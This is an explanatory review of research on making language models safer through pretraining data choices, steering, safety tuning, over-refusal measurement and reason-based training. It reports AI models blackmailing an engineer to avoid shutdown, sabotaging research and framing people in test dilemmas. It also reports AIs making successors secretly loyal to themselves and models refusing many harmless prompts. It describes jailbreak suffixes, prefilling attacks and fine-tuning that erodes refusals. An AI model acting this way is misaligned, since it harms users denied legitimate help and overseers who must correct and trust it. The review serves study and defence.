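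The team trained two models of one billion parameters on each mixture. They gave the models 3,000 prompts from each of two test sets and scored the continuations with the Perspective API, this time from 0 to 100. The table shows results for one test set, ToxiGen, whose toxic prompts are about minorities and disabled people. The loss columns show how badly each model predicts ordinary web text.

| Treatment | Toxicity, clean data | Toxicity, 10% 4chan | Loss, clean data | Loss, 10% 4chan |
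|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 41.4 | 49.5 | 2.60 | 2.62 |
| Prompt asking for respectful text | 32.1 | 29.1 | 2.62 | 2.62 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 | 2.68 | 2.71 |
| Preference training | 38.9 | 27.5 | 2.71 | 2.73 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 2.63 | 2.65 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 2.88 | 3.23 |

The base model trained on 4chan data was more toxic than the clean one, as expected, but preference training reversed the order. It lowered the clean model's toxicity score by only 2.5 points, to 38.9, and the 4chan model's by 22 points, to 27.5. On the second test set, the gap after preference training was wider, with scores of 29.7 for the clean model and 13.0 for the 4chan model. Increasing the share of 4chan data brought little further benefit, with scores of 26.9 at 15% and 29.3 at 20%.

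Supervised fine-tuning did much less, leaving the two models 1.7 points apart. That gap may not mean much given how few models the team trained. So the benefit depends a good deal on the kind of post-training that follows.

The lowest scores came from steering, in which researchers push the model's internal activity in a chosen direction while it writes, here away from toxicity. Strong steering brought the 4chan model's score down to 2.6 but damaged the model considerably. Its loss rose from 2.62 to 3.23, which means the geometric mean of the probability it gave to the correct next token fell from about 7.3% to 4.0%. The result for weak steering is more persuasive. It gave the 4chan model a score of 16.3 with a loss of 2.65, while the clean model needed strong steering to reach 19.8, with a loss of 2.88.

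Li and colleagues also attacked the models with strings of characters that a search program had found to make them comply with harmful requests. Without steering, the attack worked at least 80% of the time on both models. With strong steering, it worked on 46% of 200 requests for the clean model and 38.5% for the 4chan model. This difference of 15 requests could be due to chance.

This doesn't mean developers should collect 4chan posts, because C4 is unusually clean and ordinary web text already contains plenty of harmful material. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) classified 5.5% of the tokens in a 500-billion-token sample of a recent public corpus as belonging to harmful documents. Their definition of harm is broader than toxicity, so the 5.5% isn't directly comparable with the earlier percentage. But a developer who filters lightly may already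 have as much harmful text as the model can benefit from.

### Why bad text might make a model easier to control

The proposed explanation concerns how a model represents toxicity internally. Researchers often find that a concept corresponds to a direction in the space of a model's internal activity. A model has to represent more concepts than its space has dimensions, so some of the directions overlap. Li and colleagues measure the overlap for concept $i$ as

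$$E_i = \max_{j \neq i} |v_i \cdot v_j|,$$

where each $v$ is a direction of length 1. The measure is 0 if the concept's direction is at right angles to all the others and 1 if it lies along the same line as another. Suppose the direction for toxicity overlaps heavily with the one for religion. Pushing the model away from toxicity would then also push it away from religion, and the model would get worse at an innocent subject.

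The first test used a tiny model that had to represent twelve patterns in four dimensions. When some patterns were rare in the training data, their directions overlapped more with the others. Adding examples of the rare patterns brought their overlap down towards the average for the other patterns.

In the billion-parameter models, simple classifiers called probes were used to distinguish toxic from harmless text based on the activity of a single component. The probes were more accurate on the model trained with 25% 4chan data than on the clean one. The average difference was only about one percentage point, but the 4chan model had more components on which the probes did very well. This matters because steering changes only the best 30 of the model's 384 components.

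The explanation is plausible but incomplete. The team compared probes on models trained with 0% and 25% 4chan data, but steering worked best at 10% and then got worse, so better separation can't be the only factor in how easily steering removes toxicity. Larger models also have more dimensions, so they may separate toxicity well enough with little toxic training text. Nobody has tested this by repeating the experiment on a large model.

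Well-developed representations of bad behaviour may also have a drawback. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) describes an artificial setting in which a small model learned tasks that each had a good and a bad version. The researchers then trained the model on the bad version in one narrow area and measured how far the bad behaviour spread. On hard tasks, it spread further when the pre-training data had contained more of the bad version, and the ratio of spread to local effect rose from about 0.20 to 0.37. On easy tasks, the pre-training data made little difference. If this holds for real models, text that makes a behaviour easier to suppress could also make it easier to bring back.

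### Stories about AI

Web text contains many accounts of AI systems that lie, seize power or resist being switched off. Some of these systems are fictional, like HAL 9000, and others appear in research papers about AI risk. A model told that it is an AI assistant might behave the same way. Tice, Radmard and colleagues tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) by training four models of 6.9 billion parameters that differed mainly in the text about AI in their training data.

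The team trained one model on ordinary web text. For another, they used word lists to remove discussion of AI, along with negative portrayals of other intelligent non-human beings. This removed 9.3% of the main pre-training documents, which the team replaced by repeating some of the rest. They trained the last two models on the ordinary text plus synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems faced serious choices. The systems chose badly in one model's documents and well in the other's.

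The team tested the models on 4,174 two-option questions. In one, an AI designing its successor can make the successor faithful to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the AI's own goals. The table shows how often each base model picked the bad option.

| What the model read about AI | Questions from articles (%) | Held-out questions from textbooks (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45 | 40 |
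| Most discussion of AI removed | 31 | 22 |
| Accounts of misbehaving AI added | 51 | 40 |
| Accounts of well-behaved AI added | 9 | 6 |

A model that chose at random would score 50%, so the first model, at 45%, had hardly any preference. Its score doesn't show that web text had made it malicious. Removing discussion of AI gave it a modest preference for the good option, and adding good examples gave it a strong one.

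The 9% partly reflects training aimed at the test, because the team had generated about 2,800 documents on situations like the one in each article question. The model did just as well on the 1,503 held-out textbook questions, for which the team generated no documents. But Claude Opus 4.5 wrote both sets of questions in the same format, so the textbook results show more about how the model handles new topics than about how it would do on a different kind of test.

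The team then gave all four models the same instruction tuning and preference training. With a system prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the model trained with good examples still picked the bad option less often than the one trained on ordinary web text (9% of the time versus 34%).

After post-training, the model trained on extra accounts of misbehaving AI chose the bad option less often than the model trained on ordinary web text, which does not fit the idea that models simply imitate the AI described in their training data. Tice and colleagues suggest that the extra accounts made the behaviour easier for post-training to target, much as 4chan text made toxicity easier to remove. But the safety examples in their post-training dealt mostly with dangerous requests and toxic language, and hardly with AI systems that deceive people, so it isn't clear what the training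 would have targeted. They also trained only one model of each kind, so chance may have played a part. Timing mattered too, as some of the harm persisted after post-training when the team added accounts of misbehaving AI only late in training.

Good examples can also be added late in training. Models trained on them throughout pre-training picked the bad option 13.2% of the time after post-training, compared with 15.2% for models trained on them only in a short extra stage at the end. A developer could therefore try adding such a stage to an existing base model. However, the models with good examples scored two to four points lower on average across seven general tests. On one set of easy science questions, the score fell from 85% to 74% when the examples were included throughout training.

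Adding good examples also failed to prevent emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow set of flawed examples starts to misbehave much more widely. Tice and colleagues tested their models by asking them to choose between two written options, which is very different from running a company's computers unsupervised. They used such simple questions because their models were too weak for more realistic tests.

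### Rewriting and tagging

A developer who wants a model to know about bad text without imitating it can rewrite the text instead of deleting it. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) scored web pages from 0 (safe) to 5 (very harmful) and had a language model rewrite many of the unsafe ones. A page about a postcard of a 1920 lynching in Duluth, Minnesota, became a conversation in which a parent explains lynching to a child. The worst pages became dialogues in which an assistant refuses a request and explains why, and the team then turned these dialogues into essays on the same moral points.

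They also inserted a warning tag at random places in unsafe text. When the finished model writes, a search procedure considers several continuations and drops the half that seem most likely to lead to the tag. Someone who runs the model without this search loses part of the protection.

The team trained models with 1.7 billion parameters. After instruction tuning with safety examples, they all refused nearly every harmful request, so the team couldn't use the test to distinguish them. The team then trained the models a little further on school mathematics problems, which is harmless but tends to weaken refusals, and retested them.

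| Pre-training text | Harmful requests that succeeded after the mathematics training (%) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 38.8 |
| Only pages with a safety score of 0 | 43.8 |
| Safe pages and rewritten unsafe ones | 33.6 |
| The same, with refusal dialogues | 25.1 |
| The same, with moral essays | 20.0 |
| The same, with tags and the search procedure | about 8 |

Deleting everything unsafe gave a worse result than deleting nothing. Maini and colleagues think this is because the model had never seen unsafe patterns and so had not learned how to respond to them. They may be right, but a corpus of only the safest pages is also narrower in other ways, which could explain the result too. The later improvements came from adding refusals and essays, and it is unclear whether the model needed to know about the bad text or would have benefited from the new material anyway.

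*When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) used the same kinds of material but varied when models began training on them. Some models started immediately, some started after 20% or 60% of pre-training, and some trained only on safe pages throughout. With ordinary text generation, the base models trained only on safe pages were the least safe, and those that started at 20% or 60% were the safest. With the tag-based search, starting immediately worked best. Models that started earlier trained on more of the safety material, but more of it did not consistently make a model safer, so timing itself seems to matter.

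Rewriting training text has also worked against plain toxicity. *Detoxification for LLM* (2026) reports that training on a rewritten corpus made a model's output substantially less toxic and its writing slightly worse, with almost no effect on other tasks.

The effect on harmless requests is less clear. Maini's team found no increase in over-refusal. But when Minder and colleagues tested the finished model that Maini's team had released, it refused 33.2% of harmless prompts, about twice as many as Minder's models did. When Minder and colleagues applied their own instruction tuning to its base model, over-refusal fell to 17.3%, but attacks succeeded more often. Most of the excess refusals seem to have come from the original instruction tuning rather than the rewritten corpus.

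### Teaching the model to comment on what it reads

Two projects from 2026 leave the text in the training data and insert judgements about it. In *Beyond Safe Data*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) first asked whether a perfectly safe corpus would be enough to make a model safe. They built an artificial medical world in which compounds, alone or in pairs, lead to outcomes such as lower blood pressure or heart failure. A text may say that drug B causes heart failure, since patients need to know about side effects, but the model must not answer someone who asks which drug to use to cause heart failure.

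The researchers trained small models on different versions of this world and attacked them by writing the start of each answer, which makes a refusal less likely. When they removed every text that went from a harmful outcome to its cause, the attack still succeeded 30.6% of the time because the model had inferred the forbidden answers by reversing the permitted ones. Removing every text that mentioned a harmful outcome stopped the attack almost completely, but accuracy on harmless questions fell from 73% to 54%.

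Rewriting did worse than deletion here. When the team kept the forbidden texts but described the outcomes as dangerous, the attack succeeded 43% of the time. The rewritten texts still included which drug caused which outcome. Rewriting is attractive for texts about racism or history because it keeps the information, but that is a serious weakness when the information itself is dangerous.

Safety reflection pre-training adds a short verdict after every passage of up to about 100 words. A small classifier marks the passage as safe or as unsafe in a particular way. The model learns to write these verdicts along with the text, and instruction tuning then teaches it to check its own answers and stop if one becomes unsafe. In the medical world, this reduced the attack's success rate to 7.6%, with 75% accuracy on harmless questions.

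The team also tested the method on real web text with a 1.7-billion-parameter model. The model recognised 91% of unsafe responses, compared with 80% for a model trained to give verdicts only in post-training, but it raised slightly more false alarms. The method depends on the developer controlling both further training and how the model runs. Without that control, training on harmful examples raised the success rate of harmful requests from 7% to 79.5%.

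Minder and colleagues use comments that are more like opinions. A language model reads part of a document and writes a few first-person sentences about it, guided by a written set of values. The team added these comments to all the harmful documents and to an equal amount of harmless text, about 10% of documents in total, and trained 3-billion-parameter models on 500 billion tokens. Post-training then taught the assistant to speak in the same voice.

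On moral dilemmas not covered in training, a model trained with comments from the start chose the risky option 18 percentage points less often than a plain model. Neither deleting the harmful documents nor adding the comments only near the end of training brought a similar improvement. But adding them only near the end was enough to make the model better at resisting attempts to trick it into harmful answers.

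This seems to contradict Tice's finding that late examples work nearly as well as early ones. The results may differ because Tice's documents showed AI systems in the kinds of situation the test asked about, while Minder's comments were about ordinary web pages. Minder's model had to apply the values to dilemmas about AI, which may take more training. The benefit on the dilemmas was also only about two points in a smaller model with less training, so results from small models may understate it.

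In a further experiment on that smaller model, the team kept the comments but stopped the model from learning to predict the harmful documents. The model then did little better than a plain model on a test of how well it followed the written values. The comments seem to have worked only when the model also learned from the harmful text they were about.

### What a quality filter can tell us about a safety filter

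In May 2026, *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* compared models trained on a 670-million-token sample of raw web text with models trained on five filtered versions of it. The filters removed text that was repetitive, not in English or otherwise of low quality, and kept between 2% and 50% of the tokens. Small models did better on filtered text, but models with at least 330 million parameters did best on the raw text if they trained for long enough. This result looks like an argument against filtering of any kind.

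The researchers estimate that, for a full web corpus of 240 trillion tokens, training on raw text would start to outperform training on a standard filtered version at about $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations. That is about 2,000 times their estimate for the largest pre-training runs so far. With less computation than that, filtering for quality should still help.

The experiment measured how well models predict web pages and educational text, with no post-training or safety tests. A developer who removes instructions for making a nerve agent wants the model to be worse at predicting them, so the fact that the model would have learned something from them is not a reason to keep them. If anything, the result is more reason to worry about the few dangerous documents that a filter misses.

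It does weaken one argument for removing toxic text, that bad text makes the whole model worse. Where new text is scarce, Maini's rewriting and Minder's comments have an advantage over deletion because they keep most of what the model could learn from the original.

The researchers expect some text to do harm at any scale, such as many pages stating that the capital of France is Copenhagen. These pages look like reliable ones but give a wrong answer to the same question. Junk does less damage because a large model can recognise it and keep it separate from reliable text.

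### When deletion helps

That distinction may explain much of the apparent conflict. A 4chan thread shows how people write on 4chan, and a model can usually identify one from context. An account of an AI assistant that deceives its owner is closer to the pages about Copenhagen, because it gives a bad answer to a question the chatbot will have to answer: what does an AI assistant do next? If so, deleting accounts of misbehaving AI should help more than deleting general abuse. The results so far fit this, though no single experiment has compared the two kinds of text.

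The results also depend on whether researchers measure before or after post-training. Deletion made base models less toxic in Longpre's experiments and less likely to pick bad options in Tice's. But most people use a chatbot only after post-training, when its behaviour depends partly on how well the model can tell good conduct from bad. In both Li's and Maini's experiments, models trained on some bad text, or at least a rewritten version of it, did better after further training.

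But a model may not need bad text in its raw form. Tice's team also added good examples to the filtered corpus, and this worked about as well as adding them to the unfiltered one. Many of those examples describe an AI that considers the bad option and rejects it. A model can learn from them to recognise the bad option and reject it, without reading a story in which the AI chooses it.

The case for deletion is stronger when the information itself is dangerous. A chatbot has to recognise a request for a nerve agent recipe, but it doesn't need to know the recipe to do that. Tice and colleagues give the less obvious example of detailed discussions of how developers monitor a model's reasoning. These could help the model work out when someone is watching, so developers might want to remove them even if they keep most other writing about AI.

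Developers would still have to work out which documents cause harm, and reading them may not be enough. In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied models fine-tuned on data with narrow flaws and found that inspecting the data often doesn't show whether a model will become broadly misaligned. They had an AI system read each dataset and predict the failures before training. Its forecasts were well above chance, but not yet reliable enough for deciding which data to keep.

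## Training a model to answer safely

A base model has no consistent way of handling dangerous requests, however carefully its developer filtered the pre-training data. Safety tuning improves how it responds, but the model learns whatever pattern fits the tuning examples rather than the developer's rule itself. "Refuse anything that mentions killing" may fit those examples nearly as well as the intended rule.

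### What the training data contains

Safety-tuning data usually starts with a written policy that sets out, for each type of harm, what the model may and may not provide. The developer then collects requests on both sides of the line and pairs each with an answer that follows the policy. Here is an invented example of each part, on the subject of fraud:

- The policy lets the model explain how scams work and how to avoid them. It forbids anything a scammer could use on a victim, such as a call script or a fake message from a bank.
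- In the harmful request, a man asks for a text message that looks as if it came from a bank and will get his grandmother to reveal her card number. The answer declines because this would be fraud, and offers to help him ask her for a loan.
- In the borderline harmless request, a woman whose grandmother keeps getting strange calls asks what scammers say to get people's card numbers. The answer describes the usual stories and suggests hanging up and ringing the number on the back of the card.

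The two requests use many of the same words. If the dataset contained only the man's request, a model could learn to refuse whenever grandmothers and card numbers appear together, and the woman would get no help.

Few developers write thousands of such answers by hand. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI produces them. A reasoning model, which writes out its working before it answers, receives a request, the relevant policy and an instruction to consult that policy. A second model discards any answers that break the policy. OpenAI then deletes the policy from the requests and trains a new model on the remaining examples, so the new model has to learn to recall the policy without seeing it.

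### A few hundred examples

By 2023, developers had released many open models tuned only to follow instructions, and these would follow harmful ones too. *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues, 2023), an early experiment on how much safety data a model needs, tested the effect of adding a small amount.

The researchers found no public dataset for training a model to answer safely, so they built one from 2,000 questions that people had written to provoke harmful answers from a chatbot. GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, turned each question into an instruction and wrote a safe response, usually a refusal. For example, "How do I break into a house?" became a request for a step-by-step guide. The response apologised, said that it could not help with breaking the law, and offered help with something legal.

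The team then fine-tuned LLaMA 7B, a base model from Meta, on 20,000 general instructions plus between 100 and 2,000 of the safety examples. Without any safety examples, 44 of the 50 responses the team checked by hand were unsafe. Harmfulness scores began to fall with the first 100 safety examples, and 500 to 1,000 were enough for a large reduction. The paper summarises the amount needed as 3% safety data, or a few hundred examples. Two other models, LLaMA 13B and Falcon 7B, showed much the same pattern.

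Adding safety examples barely reduced the model's general ability. Even with 2,000 of them, scores on three standard tests of reading and common sense fell by about 0.3 points at most. But a fourth test used 50 harmless prompts that sound dangerous, such as a question about where to shoot a photo, and the model trained on 2,000 safety examples responded to more than half of them with unwarranted caution. Bianchi and colleagues suspect that their training set had too few harmless requests of this kind, like the woman's question about scammers.

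The model also learned narrowly, complying with harmful instructions more often when trained on the original questions than when trained on the rewritten instructions. Even the model trained without safety data tended to disagree with a hateful claim when asked for its opinion, but it would write an argument for the same claim if told to. A developer who tested a model only by asking for its opinions would therefore overestimate its safety.

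The models were small, and most of the harmfulness scores came from a classifier trained on the same collection of questions as the safety examples. But a second automatic grader and a blind comparison by two of the researchers supported the same conclusion. The requests were direct, with no attempt to trick the model, so the experiment shows how easily a developer can stop ordinary misuse but provides little evidence about determined attackers.

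### Measuring over-refusal

The 50 prompts came from an early version of XSTest, which became one of the standard tests of over-refusal. Its prompts include words with two meanings ("shoot a photo"), figures of speech ("kill time"), harmless targets (killing weeds) and questions about nonsensical discrimination, such as why gay people cannot travel in time. Later tests such as OKTest and OR-Bench also use harmless prompts that look harmful. Researchers usually report the compliance rate, which is the share of harmless prompts that the model answers, alongside a score on harmful requests.

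It is hard to judge whether a model has complied, because a response may contain no apology and still give the user nothing useful. Kim and Kim (2026) call this pseudo-compliance in *Refuse without Refusal*. Five graduate students labelled 550 responses for the study. A judge model instructed to look for pseudo-compliance agreed well with the students, with a kappa of 0.81 (kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect). The judge that the researchers used for harmful requests reached only 0.48. Older results that relied on spotting phrases like "I'm sorry" probably understate over-refusal.

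The classic over-refusal tests have also become too easy for the newest models. In *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, Jordan (2026) gave six commercial models 7,664 prompts from ten public test sets in August 2026 and found the classic over-refusal sets "close to saturated". Jordan logged blocks by the providers' own classifiers separately, because those blocks come from outside the model and safety tuning can't remove them.

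Specialists may still be refused much more often. In *RefusalBench* (2026), which uses biology research prompts, Claude Opus 4.7 refused 91.7% of the time on prompts classed as benign, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 41.7% of the time. Those figures come from only 12 prompts, each tried five times, and some of the refusals may have come from filters around the models. Mistral Large 3 refused 0.6% of the time, but that figure covers the whole test, including prompts outside the benign group, and could simply mean that the model answers nearly everything. One alternative framing of the same prompts also raised the refusal rate of Amazon's Nova Pro from 0.6% to 86.7%.

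### How stock refusals cause over-refusal

Most responses in the dataset that Bianchi's team built have two parts, a stock refusal ("I'm sorry, but I can't help with that") and a reason. Kim and Kim suspected that the stock refusal was causing the problem. They took 256 examples from the dataset, rewrote the responses in several ways and trained a separate model on each version, together with 1,024 general instructions. The table shows their results for Llama 3.1 8B. The harmless prompts are from XSTest, and the harmful ones are from MaliciousInstruct.

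| Safety responses used in training | Harmless prompts answered (%) | Harmful requests answered (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Stock refusal, then reason | 39 | 2 |
| Stock refusal only | 48 | 2 |
| Reason, then stock refusal | 60 | 4 |
| Reason only | 71 | 6 |
| Reason only, in general terms | 66 | 2 |
| Reason only, naming the specific act | 80 | 5 |
| One of 15 different refusals, then reason | 55 | 2 |
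| "Thank you for asking!", then reason | 44 | 4 |

Removing the stock refusal raised the model's compliance with harmless prompts from 39% to 71%, and giving reasons that named the specific act ("counterfeiting money is illegal" instead of "this kind of behavior is illegal") raised it to 80%. Opening with "Thank you for asking!", which doesn't refuse anything, lowered compliance nearly as much as the apology did (last row). The problem seems to be that every safety response starts the same way, so the model can link risky-looking words to that opening regardless of what the user wants. Varying the refusals helped about half as much as removing them.

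A further experiment linked the effect to single words. The researchers added a stock refusal only to the 51 or so responses whose requests contained a chosen word, and left the other responses with reasons alone. When the word was "shoot", the model's compliance with harmless prompts containing it fell from 88% to 72%, while it answered prompts about drugs, killing and stealing about as often as before. The effect was less specific for "money". Compliance on prompts containing that word fell from 60% to 36% when it was the chosen word, but also fell to 42% when any of the other words was chosen.

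Safety examples made up a fifth of this training data, far more than the 3% that Bianchi and colleagues recommend, so the absolute rates of over-refusal are probably higher than a developer would normally see. The ranking of the three main versions is more reliable, since it held with up to 2,048 safety examples and in models of up to 72 billion parameters. Models trained on reasons alone complied with slightly more harmful requests in the table, but on four tougher test sets that included attempts to trick the model, they complied with an average of 20%, compared with 21% for models trained on the stock refusal.

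### When the labels are right

A developer can also add borderline but harmless requests with helpful answers, which Bianchi's dataset seems to have lacked. Even then, over-refusal may persist. Chen, Hao and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation in *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models*, based on how training examples interfere with one another.

Each example nudges the model's weights in some direction. Refusals to harmful requests resemble one another, so their nudges point in similar directions and add up. The answers to borderline harmless requests vary with the subject, and their nudges are more scattered. Now take one harmless prompt, and let $m$ be the log-probability of refusing it minus the log-probability of answering it helpfully. A small training step on harmful examples changes $m$ by about

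$$\Delta m \approx \eta \, \langle u_{\text{refuse}} - u_{\text{help}},\; \bar{u}_{\text{harmful}} \rangle .$$

Here $\eta$ is the size of the step and $\bar{u}_{\text{harmful}}$ is the average nudge from the harmful examples. The other two terms are the nudges that would make the model refuse the harmless prompt or answer it, and the angle brackets measure how closely two directions agree. If the harmful examples push the model more towards refusing the harmless prompt than towards answering it, $m$ rises and the model becomes more likely to refuse, even if every label is correct.

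The proposed remedy, GOAL, finds the ten directions that account for most of the training updates from harmful examples. It removes these directions from the updates for borderline harmless prompts, so that the two kinds of example interfere less, and leaves the harmful examples' updates unchanged. A second training term moves the model's internal representations of harmful and borderline prompts further apart.

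The team tested GOAL using a training set of 200 harmful requests, 200 ordinary ones and 100 borderline ones. Llama 2 13B, a 2023 chat model that Meta had already safety-tuned, initially answered only 20% of the harmless prompts in the hardest part of OR-Bench. Ordinary fine-tuning on the 500 examples raised this to 59%, and GOAL raised it to 73%. On OKTest, whose prompts were not used in training, the model answered 72% initially, 94% after ordinary fine-tuning and 97% after GOAL. Its safety scores and general ability stayed about the same.

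So most of the improvement came from adding suitable data, and the rest came from the more sophisticated method. But ordinary fine-tuning wasn't reliable. On Google's Gemma 7B, it lowered compliance on the hard OR-Bench prompts from 62% to 58%, while GOAL raised it to 70%. All three models in the experiment are old and small, and models that already do well on these tests have less to gain.

### Judging the answer instead of the user

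The approaches described so far focus on deciding which requests to refuse. In August 2025 OpenAI described a different approach, safe-completion training, which it had used for GPT-5. Its earlier reasoning model, o3, had been trained to comply or refuse based on the user's apparent intent. Yuan and colleagues give the example of a request about igniting a material used in fireworks. The model supplied full technical details when the request was written like an engineering problem, but refused when the user asked for the same details more bluntly. A user with bad intentions could therefore get the details by rewording the request.

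OpenAI first changed the policy. Under the old rules on illegal activity, the model had to refuse a request that sought, or too closely resembled, advice or instructions for wrongdoing. Under the new ones, it must judge whether responding would give "meaningful facilitation", meaning that the answer would make a harmful act materially easier. The policy allows a broad overview of how car thieves work but not detailed help with stealing a car. Stated intent still matters. If a user says they want to blow up a building, the model should withhold even information that it could give anyone else.

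The next step is supervised fine-tuning on answers written to follow the policy. These answers now take three forms: full help with harmless requests, help limited to generalities where detail would be dangerous, and refusals of everything else, with a short reason and some safer alternatives. In one training example, a user asks about paying for gum and walking out with earbuds hidden in a bag. The answer is a refusal that mentions the legal consequences and suggests saving up for a pair.

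In reinforcement learning, two reward models then score each answer the model writes. One gives a safety score $s$ from 0 to 1, with 0 for a severe or definite breach of policy and intermediate values for minor ones. The other gives a helpfulness score $h$ from 0 to 1. An answer can earn a high $h$ by doing what the user asked or, where the policy rules that out, by explaining the refusal well and offering useful alternatives. The reward is the product

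$$r = h \cdot s .$$

The effect of multiplying is easiest to see beside a plain average of the two scores. The scores in this table are invented.

| Answer to a dangerous request | $s$ | $h$ | Product | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full instructions | 0 | 1.0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Bare refusal | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.55 |
| Refusal with reasons and safe alternatives | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Detailed answer with a minor breach | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.63 | 0.80 |

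With an average, full instructions would earn nearly as much as a bare refusal. With the product, they earn nothing and a bare refusal earns very little, so the reward strongly favours an answer that is both safe and useful. The last row shows that a gain in helpfulness can still offset a small breach of the policy, even though Yuan and colleagues describe the aim as being as helpful as possible while strictly following the policy. How often this matters depends on how harshly the safety model scores borderline answers.

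### GPT-5 against o3

OpenAI compared GPT-5 and o3 on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from real ChatGPT use, with four answers to each. GPT-5's rate of safe answers was 9 percentage points higher than o3's on dual-use prompts and 10 points higher on malicious ones. Its safe answers were also more helpful. Human reviewers who had not seen OpenAI's policy compared the models' answers to 2,000 prompts about illegal activity. They rated 90% of GPT-5's answers and 85% of o3's safe, and found GPT-5's more helpful in 56% of pairs and o3's in 32%.

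GPT-5's mistakes were also less serious. On 620 prompts related to biological weapons, graders rated 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe answers as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's. These percentages cover only the unsafe answers, so they don't measure how often either model gave one.

GPT-5 differs from o3 in much more than its safety training, so comparing them can't isolate the method's effect. To isolate it, OpenAI trained two versions of a smaller model that differed only in their safety training. The safe-completion version did better than the version trained to refuse on dual-use prompts, and about as well on harmless and malicious ones. Human reviewers rated 90% of its answers safe, against 87% for the other version, and preferred its answers for helpfulness by 53% to 30%. The method therefore seems to improve safety modestly and helpfulness a lot, and some of GPT-5's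 lead over o3 probably has other causes.

The smaller model's automatic helpfulness score rose most on malicious prompts, by more than one point on a four-point scale. Part of that rise comes from the scoring, because the scale gives a bare refusal the lowest mark and a refusal with safety advice the next one up. Safety dropped slightly on malicious requests about illegal activity, though Yuan and colleagues think the extra failures were minor. The reviewers still rated about one in ten of GPT-5's answers on illegal activity as unsafe.

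Steering, the technique that made the 4chan models less toxic, can also produce fuller refusals without retraining. In *ALTSTEER*, Kwon, Lim and colleagues (2026) steer a finished model towards refusing at first and then gradually towards offering a safe alternative. This made responses to harmful requests more constructive in two small open models, with little loss on ordinary tasks.

### Where safe completion still fails

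*OpenSafeIntent* (Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) is the most demanding independent test so far. Each of its 115 tasks has a benign, an ambiguous and a malicious version, plus four rewordings of the ambiguous one. Because the task stays the same across versions, a change in the model's answer should reflect the user's apparent intent. The researchers tested 20 models, including GPT-5.4, a successor to GPT-5 that OpenAI also trained with safe completion.

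Each answer received a score for helpfulness, and unsafe answers scored zero. GPT-5.4 had the highest average, at 0.56, compared with 0.42 across all the models. Even a perfect model would average below 1, since little useful help is possible on a malicious request. But GPT-5.4 scored only 0.63 on the ambiguous versions, where much more help is possible.

Whether a model answered safely still depended a good deal on how the request was worded. On average, a model answered all five phrasings of an ambiguous request safely in 53% of cases and all five unsafely in 21%. In the remaining 25%, some phrasings got a safe answer and others an unsafe one, so a user who got a safe answer could have got an unsafe one by rewording the request.

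The middle course in OpenAI's scheme is to give high-level help without the details. Across all the models, graders found 58% of high-level answers to ambiguous requests unsafe, slightly more than the 52% for direct answers. An overview can still point out the weak spot in a lock or a payment system. When models turned the request into a safer task and answered that one concretely, 19% of the answers were unsafe. The comparison may be unfair to high-level answers, because models might choose them for the riskiest requests. Even so, developers shouldn't assume that simply training a model to be vague on dangerous subjects will make its answers safe.

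Uppaal and colleagues also returned to the ambiguous requests that each model had answered unsafely and asked the model how one should respond. GPT-5.4 more often chose a restricted answer or a refusal. It had given the unsafe details even though it could recognise the risk when asked, so more training on the boundary between safe and unsafe answers might not fix the problem.

The exact percentages are uncertain. One model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded all the answers. When the team compared its harm scores with those of human annotators, the two agreed least on ambiguous requests, the category that matters most here. The model appears to have rated those answers as less harmful than people did, so the true failure rates could be higher. GPT-5.4 wrote the test prompts, which may have affected its own result.

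### Teaching the reasons

Anthropic has gone further in training on explanations. Its work began with misconduct by the models themselves rather than dangerous requests from users. In 2025 its researchers placed models in fictional dilemmas where, for example, an AI agent learns that an engineer plans to shut it down and is having an affair. Claude Opus 4 used blackmail in up to 96% of runs of one such test, according to *Teaching Claude why*, Anthropic's short public account of the work that followed. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) give the full version in *Teaching Claude Why*.

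They trace the failure mainly to a gap in the training data. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of conversations with a user, but the tests gave the model tools and a job to do on its own. Without relevant safety training, the model seems to have fallen back on what it had learned in pre-training about how an AI behaves in such a story.

Researchers had Claude generate tens of thousands of ethical dilemmas and fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 responses in which the model behaved well. Although the training examples were close copies of the tests, the model's average rate of misconduct across three tests (blackmail, sabotaging research and framing somebody for a crime) fell only from 22% to 15%.

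Next they kept the dilemmas and changed the responses. They generated the new responses with an added instruction to think carefully about ethics and the role of AI, then removed that instruction before training, much as OpenAI removes its policy text. The model still did the right thing in every example, but now it explained why. Misconduct fell to about 3%, and to about 1% with nearly three times as much data.

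The most efficient dataset looked quite different from the tests. In "difficult advice", the user faces the dilemma and Claude only gives advice, with no tools and nothing at stake for itself. Three million tokens of this data worked as well as 85 million tokens of data that closely copied the tests. The team also ran a separate automated audit for many kinds of misconduct in other situations. Training on the close copies did not improve results on this audit, while the model trained on difficult advice had the best overall score. A developer who trained on the close copies and ran only the original tests would have wrongly thought the problem was solved.

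Claude wrote the advice, starting from a section of its constitution, the document in which Anthropic sets out how Claude should behave and why. It drafted a user's request, revised the request, wrote an answer and rewrote the answer to fit that section better. Leaving out the final rewrite raised misconduct from about 1% to 19%, nearly its original level. Leaving out the revision of the request made hardly any difference.

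Kutasov and colleagues conclude that reasons matter more than actions. That is plausible, but a rewritten answer may also be clearer, more thorough or wiser, and the experiment doesn't separate these possibilities. The researchers acknowledge that they can't fully explain several of their results.

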